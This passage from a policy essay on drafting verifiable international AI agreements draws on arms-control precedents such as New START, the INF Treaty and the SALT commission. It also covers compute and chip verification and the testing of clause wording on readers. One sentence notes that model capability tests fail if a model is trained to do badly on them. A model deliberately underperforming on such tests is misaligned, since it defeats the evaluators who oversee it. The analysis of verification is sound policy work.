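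By early 1976 the Soviet Union had missed the deadline for 41 launchers. It admitted this before the Americans raised it, promised to finish by June 1, and agreed to send no more replacement submarines on sea trials until then. The State Department later reported that the Soviets had kept both promises.

The Soviet Union also had complaints. It objected to the large shelters that the United States put over missile silos during construction work, because Soviet satellites couldn't see what was underneath. The United States said the shelters only kept out bad weather, but it cut their size almost in half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979. SALT II then turned the dispute into a written rule, through a common understanding that banned silo shelters that impeded verification.

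The commission met in private, and neither side could publish its proceedings without the other's consent. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, thought this made the exchanges more candid. He told senators that Soviet officials would tolerate the word "cheating" in a closed room but not in public. But secrecy also kept outsiders from seeing how the two governments had interpreted their agreement, and the dismantling procedures were still secret in 1979.

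Buchheim and Graybeal both judged the commission a success, though both had served as commissioners. The Senate Intelligence Committee also called it valuable for resolving ambiguities, at least "when the United States aggressively pursues them". It was less useful when a government would not give way. The commission could not resolve the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar in the 1980s, and the Soviet Union did not admit until 1989 that the radar violated the ABM Treaty.

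### A commission for AI

Two sessions a year would be too few for AI. Nearly two years passed between the first SS-19 test and the American complaint, and in that time an AI developer might replace a disputed model several times. An AI commission could meet every three months, review its figures every six months, and hold an urgent meeting within days.

In a commission with two members, both have to agree to any change. A larger commission could adopt technical figures by a two-thirds vote and let a government opt out by written notice within 60 days. Members might then be bound by different figures, but everyone would know which figures each member had accepted. That is better than a decision that outvoted members feel free to ignore. Changes to the duties themselves should still require the consent of every government, and often the approval of a legislature.

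The commission also needs people who can check a compute estimate or repeat a capability test. The US-Soviet commission relied on each government's own experts, while the chemical weapons body has a joint scientific board. A joint board gives everyone the same account of the facts, although rival governments may not trust it with secrets. An easier option is for engineers from both sides to work through the same example and record where their results differ. AI companies will have to supply some of this expertise, but their employees should not set the thresholds, because the companies would benefit from lax ones.

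Finally, the drafters have to decide what happens if the commission can't agree. Keeping the old figures favors whichever side likes them, as with compute thresholds. For a dispute about a particular model, the better default depends on the duty. If the two sides only have to report accidents, they can treat the model as covered, since the worst result is an unnecessary report. An invented clause might read:

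> The commission will meet every three months, and within five days of a request from either side. It will review Annex A every six months, and changes will take effect when both commissioners sign them. If the sides disagree about whether this agreement covers a model, they will treat the model as covered until the commission decides otherwise. The commission will publish its decisions in both languages and keep its discussions private.

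The same default would be risky in an agreement to keep dangerous models off the market. A government could block a foreign competitor's product indefinitely by claiming that the agreement covered it and then refusing to settle the question. In such an agreement, the drafters could let the default expire after 30 days unless the government that made the claim has produced test results to support it.

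## Writing verification so that it settles the meaning

A commission deals with disputes after they arise, but the parties can prevent many of them by agreeing early on how each side will verify that the other is keeping its promises. To write a verification procedure, they have to decide what an inspector will count and how. The procedure then becomes the working definition, because officials on both sides will usually treat whatever the inspector counts as the thing the agreement limits.

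"One deployed warhead" had no fixed meaning until negotiators wrote down how to count it. Writing that rule went further than measuring nuclear tests under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, where both sides already agreed on what a kiloton meant.

### New START's counting rules

In 2010, the United States and Russia signed New START, a treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons. *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* allowed each side up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 missile launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

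For missiles, New START counted the reentry vehicles on board each one. A reentry vehicle is the shell that protects a single warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. An earlier agreement, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty*, instead attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. A Trident II missile carrying four warheads would have counted as eight under the old rule but counted as four under New START.

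The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that each bomber counted as one warhead no matter what it could carry. Ten fully loaded B-52H bombers could carry 200 nuclear cruise missiles and would still have counted as ten warheads. The negotiators chose this rule because neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so an inspector who looked inside would normally have counted zero.

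The treaty also made each weapon count from a moment that outsiders had some chance of observing. A missile counted once it first left the factory, and a silo once its door was installed and closed. The parties treated a launch canister as full once it left the loading plant, so nobody had to open one to check.

Each side gave the other a database of its weapons and reported changes to it. Inspectors could then compare the database with what they saw. At a missile base, the hosts stated how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose a missile to check. The hosts could cover the reentry vehicles so that the inspectors could count them without learning their design.

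Article VIII required a government that realized its own actions might look ambiguous to take steps to prevent misunderstandings, such as explaining the actions in advance. An AI agreement could copy that duty almost unchanged.

### The launchers the United States converted

New START let a party remove a launcher or bomber from the count by converting it so it could no longer launch long-range missiles or carry nuclear weapons. The United States disabled 56 missile tubes, four on each of its 14 submarines, and converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons. In February 2018 it declared 800 launchers and bombers, the most the treaty allowed.

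Russia replied that it could not confirm the converted tubes and bombers were unable to serve their former roles. It also objected that the United States had left out four silos by calling them training silos. If all of these counted, the American total was 800 + 56 + 41 + 4 = 901. The United States said that its conversions met the treaty's requirements and that the treaty did not require them to be permanent.

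Russian inspectors could look at a converted tube, and the treaty required a demonstration of the first conversion of each type. But the parties had no agreed test for when a tube stopped being a launcher. The US-Soviet commission of the 1970s had ruled that restoring a dismantled launcher could not take substantially less time than building a new one. With a similar rule for converted tubes, the two governments could at least have argued about how many months restoring one would take.

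The dispute was unresolved when the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said the United States had confirmed it was ready to refit some aircraft for nuclear weapons, according to Vesti's *Гатилов: СНВ-3 не был продлен в феврале из-за позиции Вашингтона* (2026). If so, at least some bomber conversions were reversible, as Russia had feared, though this doesn't prove they broke the treaty.

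Verification had stopped well before the treaty expired. Inspections ended in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The State Department later reported that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during 2024. The definition of a warhead had not changed, but American officials could no longer count Russian warheads in person.

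Moscow offered to keep the main limits after New START expired, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The word "drastic" is much vaguer than a counting rule. In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

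On November 19, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contains no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### A careful definition with nobody left to check it

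The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. It defined a cruise missile's range as the greatest distance its standard design could fly before running out of fuel. A government therefore couldn't escape the ban by testing a missile only over short distances.

The parties still spent the treaty's last years accusing each other of violations.

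| Subject | What both sides accepted by 2019 | What they disputed | Kind of dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's 9M729 cruise missile | The missile existed, and the 500-kilometer rule applied to it. | How far it could fly | Fact |
| American missile-defense launchers in Romania and Poland | US Navy ships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from similar launchers. | Whether a launcher on land counts if it could be adapted to fire them | Mostly meaning |
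| American armed drones | They fly long distances without a pilot and carry weapons. | Whether an aircraft that returns and lands is a "cruise missile" | Meaning |

American officials said Russia had first flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and had then flown it a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Russia said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometers and put a missile canister on display in January 2019. The United States refused to attend the display because a canister doesn't show how far a missile can fly.

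Inspectors with a right to examine the fuel tank and engine might have settled that dispute, but better wording would not have. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, on schedule, because their main purpose was to confirm that both sides had destroyed their old missiles and stopped making them. The negotiators had not provided for inspections of a new missile 20 years later.

The drone dispute was different because no measurement could resolve it. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that uses aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. Read literally, this definition covers modern armed drones, which hardly anyone had in mind in 1987. One more sentence excluding vehicles that normally return and land would have settled the dispute.

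The launchers raised questions about both the facts and the treaty's meaning. The United States said its land-based launchers lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks, which an inspector could have checked. But Russia could still have argued that the treaty covered any launcher to which engineers could add the missing parts. In August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a land-based launcher of the same family, but said the setup differed from the one in Romania.

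### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. This wording protects vaccine research and also covers germs that nobody has invented yet. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar ban based on purpose, but it adds declarations and inspectors. The biological convention has no inspectors and no agreed quantities.

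As a result, the same stock of anthrax can be legal or illegal depending on why a government keeps it. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running a military biological program in Ukrainian laboratories. Washington and Kyiv said the laboratories did public health work. The convention's members held a special meeting but could not agree on a conclusion. The UN Security Council then rejected Russia's request for an investigation, with only Russia and China voting for it. Most governments found the accusation unconvincing, but the convention had no standard procedure for disproving it.

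Governments tried to add inspections through a protocol, which they negotiated from 1995 until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defense secrets at risk. Both objections also come up in discussions of AI.

### What outsiders can observe about AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work.

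These methods can support a rule only if drafters can express it as a measurable property of a model, its data or its code. A good first test for any clause is whether they can express it this way.

| What to observe | Wording it can support (invented) | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and buildings | "Each side will declare every cluster larger than 10,000 H100 chips." | Usable now for large sites that nobody is hiding |
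| Power and network traffic | "Operators will record all work done on a declared cluster." | Researchers have designs, but need to build and attack them. |
| Records of training | "No training run will exceed 10^27 operations." | The basic method exists, but a cheat may be able to fake a record. |
| Tests of models | "Neither side will release a model that passes Test Set A." | Usable now if the developer cooperates |
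| Staff | Any of the above | Quick to start, but nobody knows how well it would work. |

**Chips** are the easiest of these to follow because a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had identified the sites of only about 15 percent, though it looked only for large sites.

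Satellites can find data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. In one test, a computer program recognized every data center above that size and missed all four below it. The sample was tiny, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container.

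These detection limits affect which thresholds a drafter can use. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^18 operations per second. They would reach 10^25 operations in 29 days, 10^26 in about ten months and 10^27 in eight years. Satellites can therefore help enforce a limit of 10^27, but a hidden site near the edge of what they can detect could exceed 10^25 in a month.

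Power sensors could show whether a known data center is doing more work than its operator declared. If the chips use much more electricity than the declared work needs, the operator needs to explain the difference. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic on a data center's link to the outside world, as raw evidence of how the operator used the chips. Neither method finds undeclared data centers.

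A **training record** contains the data, the settings and snapshots of the model taken during training. An inspector can choose two snapshots, repeat the training between them, and check whether the result roughly matches the later one. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might fake results it never computed, and that tests to catch this need more work.

Model tests can check a capability directly, unless the developer has trained the model to do badly on them. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential tests with Anthropic.

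Staff know a lot about the projects they work on, so a large secret project would need many people to keep quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. The number of people needed may fall as AI does more of the research, and a government can restrict a secret project to people it trusts.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify detailed rules on data-center computing, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. They thought a crash program could cover a few important data centers in about a year. Both estimates depend on governments choosing to do the work.

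Combining verification methods makes cheating easier to detect. If two checks are independent, a cheat with a 20 percent chance of getting past one and a 5 percent chance of getting past the other has a 1 percent chance (0.20 × 0.05) of getting past both. But a government that controls both the staff and the sensors might defeat both checks at once, in which case they are not independent.

### One promise written in two ways

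Suppose two governments want to prevent the training of an AI system that people could not control. After a summit, they might announce:

> Neither side will carry out a training run that is dangerous to humanity.

Drafters who start from the inspector's job might write this instead, with invented figures:

> Each side will declare every cluster on its territory that has more computing capacity than 10,000 H100 chips. Clusters that train a model together count as one cluster. For every training run, the operator of a declared cluster will record the dates, the chips used and the number of operations, counted under Annex A, and will save daily snapshots of the model. No run will exceed 10^27 operations. Inspectors may read the power meters and repeat any part of a run.

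| Question | "Dangerous to humanity" | Declared clusters and a compute record |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the inspector go? | Possibly any laboratory, since there is no list | To the declared clusters, and to suspicious sites if the text allows it |
| What does the inspector look at? | Research plans, test results and expert opinions, with no agreement on which matter | Chip serial numbers, power readings, training records and snapshots |
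| What counts as a violation? | A run that the inspector thinks is too dangerous | An undeclared cluster, a missing record or a run above the limit |
| What can the government answer? | "Our experts considered it safe." | It has to explain a particular gap. |

Suppose a declared cluster of 10,000 H100s reports one run of 5 × 10^24 operations in April. At 40 percent of peak speed, the run would take about 15 days, but the power meter shows the chips working hard all month. The operator says the chips ran at only 20 percent. The inspector repeats part of the run on the same kind of chip and measures the speed. If the speed is near 40 percent, about two weeks of computing are unexplained.

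The annex should state how large an unexplained gap can be before it counts as a violation. Without a figure, the two sides would have the same evidence but no agreed way to judge it, as happened with the converted submarine tubes. A limit of 10 percent of a month's computing would allow for measurement errors and still catch this case.

The declaration limit also needs to be low enough that an undeclared cluster cannot quickly reach the main limit of 10^27 operations. A cluster just below the declaration limit would take about eight years to reach it. If the parties had set the declaration limit at 100,000 chips, a legal but undeclared cluster could exceed the main limit in less than ten months. The clause counts linked clusters as one for the same reason.

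### Objections to checkable wording

Companies and governments will object that inspection exposes secrets, because a full training record contains a developer's most valuable property, including the model itself. Harack and colleagues suggest that the developer first hand over a cryptographic commitment, a short code that would show whether a file had later been changed without revealing its contents. The parties would later check the file in a data center they had built and guarded together, and only the result would leave the building. This resembles covering the reentry vehicles before an inspector counts them, but it is much harder. It is not clear that anyone can make such a center secure enough.

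Monitoring equipment also creates a security risk, because a rival could use a sensor to spy on a data center or sabotage it. Baker and colleagues propose simple devices with published designs and no internet connection, and both sides could take random samples apart. Governments can reduce the risk further by keeping AI data centers away from secret weapons sites. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were, which is a precedent for telling a rival where data centers are, though some will object to doing so.

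The hardest objection to answer is that a checkable limit may miss dangerous models. These models will need less compute over time, so the parties would have to keep lowering the limit, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that hidden sites become much harder to find as they shrink. The four treaty proposals they compare set their bans between 10^24 and 10^27 operations, and inspectors could probably enforce only the upper end of that range with much confidence.

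New START also measured the danger imperfectly, since it counted a bomber with 20 missiles as one warhead. Both governments could accept this because they knew about the discrepancy and each had bombers. The gap between what an AI limit measures and the actual danger is harder to predict, and one side may learn to exploit it first.

Drafters can keep the broad purpose in the text and use it to revise the limits:

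> The purpose of this agreement is to prevent the training of AI systems that people cannot control. A training run that meets the limits in Annex A complies with this agreement. If a smaller run produces a system that fails the agreed safety test, the operator will stop training that system, and the commission will meet within five days to revise the limits.

They could instead make the purpose a separate ban, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. That would cover dangerous runs below the limit, but it would also let each government accuse the other of violating a standard that no inspector can apply. The clause above avoids such accusations, but under it a developer could train a dangerous system within the limits without breaking the agreement, unless the developer continued after the test caught it.

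## Testing the draft on readers before signature

Even a clause with definitions, annexes and an inspection procedure can leave cases in which the two sides would act differently. Its drafters will often miss these cases because, after months of talks, they know what they meant and tend to assume that others will read the words the same way. A better way to find such cases is to give the draft to people like those who will have to apply it, and compare how they interpret it before anyone signs.

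### Why drafters overestimate agreement

False consensus bias is the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's view. Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, looked for it in people reading insurance disputes. They gave each of 120 people in line at a park concession stand one of two stories. In one, workers fell ill after inhaling contaminated sand from sandblasters, and readers decided whether "pollution" had caused the illness. In the other, a ski lodge's blasting damaged a nearby house, and readers decided whether "earth movement" had caused the damage. American courts have disagreed about both terms in similar cases.

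Each person answered the question and then estimated how many of 100 other readers would agree. The researchers later gave the same stories to 64 judges, who also estimated how many of 100 judges would agree with them.

| Readers and term | Answer | Share who gave it | Average estimate of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, "pollution" | Yes | 45% | 61% |
| Public, "pollution" | No | 42% | 63% |
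| Public, "earth movement" | Yes | 40% | 67% |
| Public, "earth movement" | No | 40% | 63% |
| Judges, "pollution" | Yes | 12% | 70% |
| Judges, "pollution" | No | 61% | 69% |
| Judges, "earth movement" | Yes | 23% | 71% |
| Judges, "earth movement" | No | 71% | 73% |

The remaining readers could not decide. The public split almost evenly, yet people on both sides thought they were in a clear majority. The judges agreed with one another more often, but judges in the minority didn't realize that most of the others disagreed with them. Most readers in both groups were at least moderately confident. Members of the public gave similar answers whether a "yes" helped the insurer or the policyholder, so they were not simply taking sides. A larger replication has since found the same bias, although the size of the bias varied between contracts.

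The cases were hard because they were unusual. Nearly everyone would call a mudslide earth movement, but as events become less typical, people start to give opposite answers. Solan and colleagues describe an older experiment about a man who calls in sick to go to a game, then turns out to have food poisoning. In that experiment, 57 percent of readers said he had lied and 31 percent said he had not.

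Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to help. In another experiment that Solan and colleagues cite, students who had just learned about it still overestimated how many others agreed with them.

Readers' preferences can also affect whether they find a text clear. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010), in *Ambiguity About Ambiguity*, surveyed nearly 1,000 law students about the meaning of statutes. Students' answers depended strongly on their policy preferences when they were asked whether a text was ambiguous to them personally. This bias did not appear when they were asked whether ordinary readers would agree on the meaning.

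A drafter who wants a colleague's opinion should therefore ask "Would other people read this differently?" rather than "Is this clear to you?" But Solan's readers answered a question much like the first, and members of the public still overestimated agreement by about 20 percentage points. Having several people apply the clause and counting their answers is safer.

Some of the test readers should have taken no part in the negotiations. *Does Exposure to Preparatory Work Affect Treaty Interpretation?* (Shereshevsky and Noah, 2017) tested whether people could ignore a treaty's drafting record when the rules did not allow them to use it. The record influenced students of international law, but the study found no such effect among experts. Experienced treaty lawyers may therefore be able to set aside what they heard in the talks, but an engineer who sat in may find that harder.

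### Health officials in 142 countries

The closest real test of many governments reading one clause comes from public health. The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among nearly all countries, require governments to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of events that may become international emergencies. Annex 2 of the regulations helps officials decide which events qualify. It asks four questions:

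1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

Two "yes" answers mean that the government must notify WHO. A few diseases, including smallpox and wild polio, require notification whatever the answers.

Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011), in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, tested Annex 2 on the national offices responsible for contacting WHO. They wrote ten short fictitious scenarios, which 142 of the 193 invited offices assessed. Seven public health experts assessed the same scenarios separately.

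In six scenarios, 76 to 91 percent of the offices said that the event required notification. In the other four, the most common answer got only 54 to 60 percent. One of the first six was a case of wild polio, which is on the automatic list, yet at least 9 percent of the offices did not say that they had to notify WHO.

Because the researchers recorded the answer to each question, they could see where the readers disagreed.

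| Scenario | What the offices disagreed about |
|---|---|
| Dengue cases increase moderately. | How large an increase is "serious" |
| Bacteria resistant to all antibiotics appear in one place. | Whether growing resistance is still "unexpected" |
| Health workers die of an unexplained pneumonia. | Whether a "significant risk" of spread means that the disease could spread or that it is about to |
| Animals catch foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people. | Whether an animal disease has a "serious" impact on public health |

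The offices disagreed most on the question about international spread. Across the nine scenarios that required the four questions, fewer than 60 percent of the offices agreed on an answer in ten instances, five of which concerned spread.

Two "yes" answers require notification, but 64 percent of the offices broke this simple rule at least once. Some presumably decided whether an event felt important before they filled in the answers. Offices that made more frequent use of Annex 2 matched the experts somewhat better, which suggests that practice helps.

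Most errors were decisions to notify when the experts thought it unnecessary. A median of 82 percent of the offices agreed with the experts on events that the experts thought required notification, compared with 51 percent on events that they thought did not. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* found a similar pattern when one investigator applied Annex 2 to past outbreaks. The investigator flagged 96 percent of the events that a separate panel considered internationally important, but also 62 percent of those it did not. Unnecessary reports do little harm if there are few of them.

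Haustein and colleagues measured what officials said they would do, but a real outbreak brings political pressure that a survey does not. WHO had found that in practice these offices were not yet a major source of early information. The survey still showed which words needed clarifying, and the researchers recommended clearer definitions and more example scenarios. The governments could have run the same test before adopting the regulations.

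### Sorting borderline cases

Two governments can run a small version of this test in a few days. Suppose they have drafted the following clause:

> Each side will notify the other before a developer on its territory releases a covered model.

Each delegation writes ten short cases, and the two sides combine them into a list of 20. Most should be borderline, but a few should be obvious, to catch readers who aren't paying attention. Each case should state all the relevant facts, such as who gets access and when, so that readers disagree only about what the draft's words mean.

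Each side then gives the list to several of its lawyers and engineers, who work alone from the version in their own language. They mark each case "notify" or "do not notify" and write down the word in the clause that decided it. If a government's own lawyers and engineers disagree, the clause already has a problem. Each government then settles on one answer per case, and the two exchange lists at the same time so that neither can copy the other.

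Suppose the two sides disagree about six of the 20 cases.

| Case | Side A | Side B | Deciding word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 invited testers get access. | Notify | Do not | "releases" |
| One bank buys access. | Notify | Do not | "releases" |
| The developer's own government gets access. | Notify | Do not | "releases" |
| A phone app uses the model, but the developer doesn't announce it. | Notify | Do not | "releases" |
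| The developer trains a model already on sale for another month. | Do not | Notify | "model" |
| The developer starts selling a smaller version of a model already on sale. | Do not | Notify | "model" |

Side A thinks a developer releases a model by giving any outsider access, while Side B thinks a release has to be public and announced. They also disagree about when a changed model becomes a new one. Two sentences would cover all six cases:

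> A developer releases a model when it first gives anyone outside the company access to it. An updated or smaller version of a released model does not need a new notice.

When test readers disagree about what a clause means, one side may have misread it. Garner, in *Ambiguity in Law*, argues that disagreement alone does not establish ambiguity. That matters to a judge, who has to decide which party is right, but a drafter can usually fix the wording without deciding who read it correctly.

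Adopting the majority's reading doesn't help much either. In *Interpreting a Contract*, Ben-Shahar, Strahilevitz and colleagues propose surveying consumers about a disputed contract term and adopting the meaning that a clear majority prefers. But if eight American readers say "notify" and two Chinese readers say "do not", the 80 percent majority hides the disagreement between the two sides.

After redrafting, the two sides need a second round of testing with new cases, because readers will remember the old ones and the drafters may have fixed only those. The new wording can also create its own borderline cases. For example, it may be unclear whether a subsidiary or a contractor is "outside the company". The sides can stop when a fresh set of cases produces no disagreement that would matter in practice.

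### Measuring agreement with kappa

In the example, both sides said "notify" in eight cases and "do not" in six. They split on the other six.

| | Side B: notify | Side B: do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side A: notify | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Side A: do not | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The two sides agreed on 14 of the 20 cases, or 70 percent, but they would have agreed on some by chance. Side A said "notify" in 60 percent of cases and Side B in 50 percent. If their answers were unrelated, they would both say "notify" in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 percent of cases and both say "do not" in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent, so chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement.

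Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4

A kappa of 0 means that the sides agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree. The kappa here is 0.4, which is poor for a duty that both governments will rely on.

The figure also depends heavily on which cases the drafters chose. Suppose they add ten cases that clearly require notice and ten that clearly don't, and the sides agree on all of them. Agreement rises to 34 out of 40, or 85 percent. Chance agreement is still 50 percent, so kappa rises to 0.7, although the clause hasn't changed. Kappa can also be misleadingly low. If both sides say "notify" in 18 of 20 cases, and each side alone says "notify" in one of the other two, they agree 90 percent of the time, but kappa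 is slightly below zero because chance agreement is 90.5 percent.

Twenty cases are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample of future cases, the margin of error around 0.4 would be about 0.4 in either direction, so a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 after a redraft could easily be due to chance.

Kappa also gives every disagreement equal weight, even though a split over a model that can attack power grids might cause a crisis and a split over 300 testers might cause only minor awkwardness. Drafters can use kappa as a rough check on whether a clause is improving, if each round has a similar mix of cases. The list of splits is more useful because it shows which words to change.

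### Language models as extra readers

Testing a draft on human readers is slow and expensive, so drafters may want to ask a language model what a clause means. Some American judges and legal scholars have done this to find the ordinary meaning of words, reasoning that a model trained on huge amounts of text should reflect how people use language.

The evidence for this is weak. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models' and people's answers to similar questions of legal interpretation and found at best a moderate correlation. The law professor Jonathan Choi found in 2025 that models' legal judgments were highly sensitive to the phrasing of the prompt, so a negotiator could keep rewording the question until a model gave the answer they wanted. Today's models are far more capable than the ones in these studies and may do better, but a more capable model does not necessarily read a clause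 the way a tired official in another country would.

Many models also learn from far more English than Chinese text, so a model reading the Chinese version of a bilingual agreement might give *anquan* the narrower sense of the English word "safety". Nobody seems to have measured this effect in treaty language. Drafters can check for it by giving a model the same 20 cases in separate sessions, first with the Chinese text and then with the English. If the answers differ, a bilingual lawyer should review the clause. Matching answers offer little reassurance, since the model may have made the same mistake twice. Drafters also shouldn't treat a hundred answers from one model as answers from a hundred independent readers.

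Models are probably more useful for writing cases than for judging them. A drafter could ask a model for 50 situations in which one plausible reading of "releases" requires a notice and another does not. A person would then have to discard the silly or repetitive ones, but each takes only a few seconds to reject. The list might include a case that neither delegation would have thought of, such as a bankrupt developer whose creditors sell the model.

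Drafters also need to keep the text confidential. A delegation should not paste the draft into a chatbot run by a company in the other country. Each side could use a model on its own computers and share only the cases the model generates.

### When one side hides its reading

The procedure assumes both sides answer honestly. A government that plans to exploit a narrow reading of "releases" might give the broad answers the other side wants, sign the agreement, and announce its real reading a year later.

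Some evidence suggests that lawyers resist pressure to reach the conclusion their client wants. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil 2026) reports on a writing contest in which 450 law students and practitioners advised on whether a fictional treaty restricted a new satellite. Some worked for a neutral registration office, and others for the government that had developed the satellite and badly wanted to launch it. The client's interest had no statistically significant effect on the lawyers' conclusions, but it did change their arguments. Lawyers for the neutral office emphasized the plain meaning of the text, while those who advised the government to hold back emphasized the government's credibility.

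This result seems to conflict with the law students' biased answers about ambiguity, but the incentives were different. Canfil's participants competed for about $25,000 in prizes, awarded partly for persuasiveness, so a far-fetched argument could cost them money. They also had nothing to gain from the launch. A real government lawyer may work for a minister who has already decided, and the Reagan administration found lawyers to defend its broad reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

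Drafters can make it harder for a government to hide how it reads the text by including each test case twice, some distance apart, with the countries reversed. In one version, readers decide whether Side B owes a notice when its own developer gives 300 testers access. In the other, they decide whether Side A owes one when its developer does the same. A government that expects a notice but would not send one is applying the duty only to the other side. A careful government will notice the reversal and answer consistently, but it must then either accept the duty for itself or give up the notices it wants from the other side.

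A side may also refuse to take part because it wants a term to stay vague. The test is a bad idea for terms that both governments have left vague on purpose, since it would force the argument they agreed to postpone.

### A signed record of the cases

If the two sides sign the final list of cases and answers, each has more reason to answer truthfully. A government that signed the entry "300 invited testers: notify" can still break its promise, but it can't credibly claim that it always understood "releases" to mean a public launch. An entry such as "a rocket puts a satellite into orbit" would have forced the United States and North Korea to settle their Leap Day dispute before they announced a deal.

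Signing also gives the list more legal weight. In a treaty, a signed list would count as context for interpretation, not just as drafting history. Many commentators give drafting history only a minor role, though Mortenson questions this view in *The Travaux of Travaux*. The drafters of a non-binding agreement should state what the list is for.

A list of cases must not replace the general rule. Canfil also varied the invented treaty's wording and the satellite's technology. Readers readily applied a specific definition to a satellite with a familiar kind of orbit, but tended to conclude that it did not restrict one with an orbit the drafters had not foreseen. With more general wording, they tended to restrict both. A list of 20 cases from 2026 could have the same weakness if a government treats it as complete. The drafters can reduce that risk by keeping the general clause, giving a reason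 for each answer, and adding a paragraph like this:

> Annex C is part of this agreement. It lists 20 cases and explains whether each requires a notice. The cases are examples. If a case is not in the annex, the sides will apply the general rule and the reasons given for the most similar cases.

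## A worked draft: telling the other side about a serious AI incident

In September 2026 the United States and China promised to set up a channel for AI incidents, and each government published one sentence about it. To turn that promise into a workable obligation, a drafter has to decide what the channel is for, what each side must send through it, and how soon.

### What officials have said about the channel

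The original American proposal was narrower than the published promise. Bessent described it as a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). Neither government's September text includes the national security condition. A week after the summit, the headline of Brown (2026) was still *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*.

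The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that in November, Bessent said the wider AI dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected each government to use the channel to warn the other quickly about serious incidents with its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the two governments have not defined "incident", said who will staff the channel, or explained how to respond to an alert. It also cites a warning by the writer Christopher LaRoche that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

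Chinese commentators have asked similar questions. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wanted the two governments to settle how soon to report, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report. It wrote that time had been very short in September and that the governments planned to take up specifics in November. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, identified the main dispute as who decides that a threat is serious, and whether one side could set the threshold alone.

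The Shenzhen summit does not seem to have answered these questions. Trump said he and Xi favored "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On November 24, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next exchange as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have published rules for the channel by early December.

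The officials' remarks suggest two purposes for a warning, and a draft has to serve both. The warning can help the other country protect itself from a runaway or stolen model, and it can keep that country from mistaking an accident for an attack.

### Existing definitions of a serious incident

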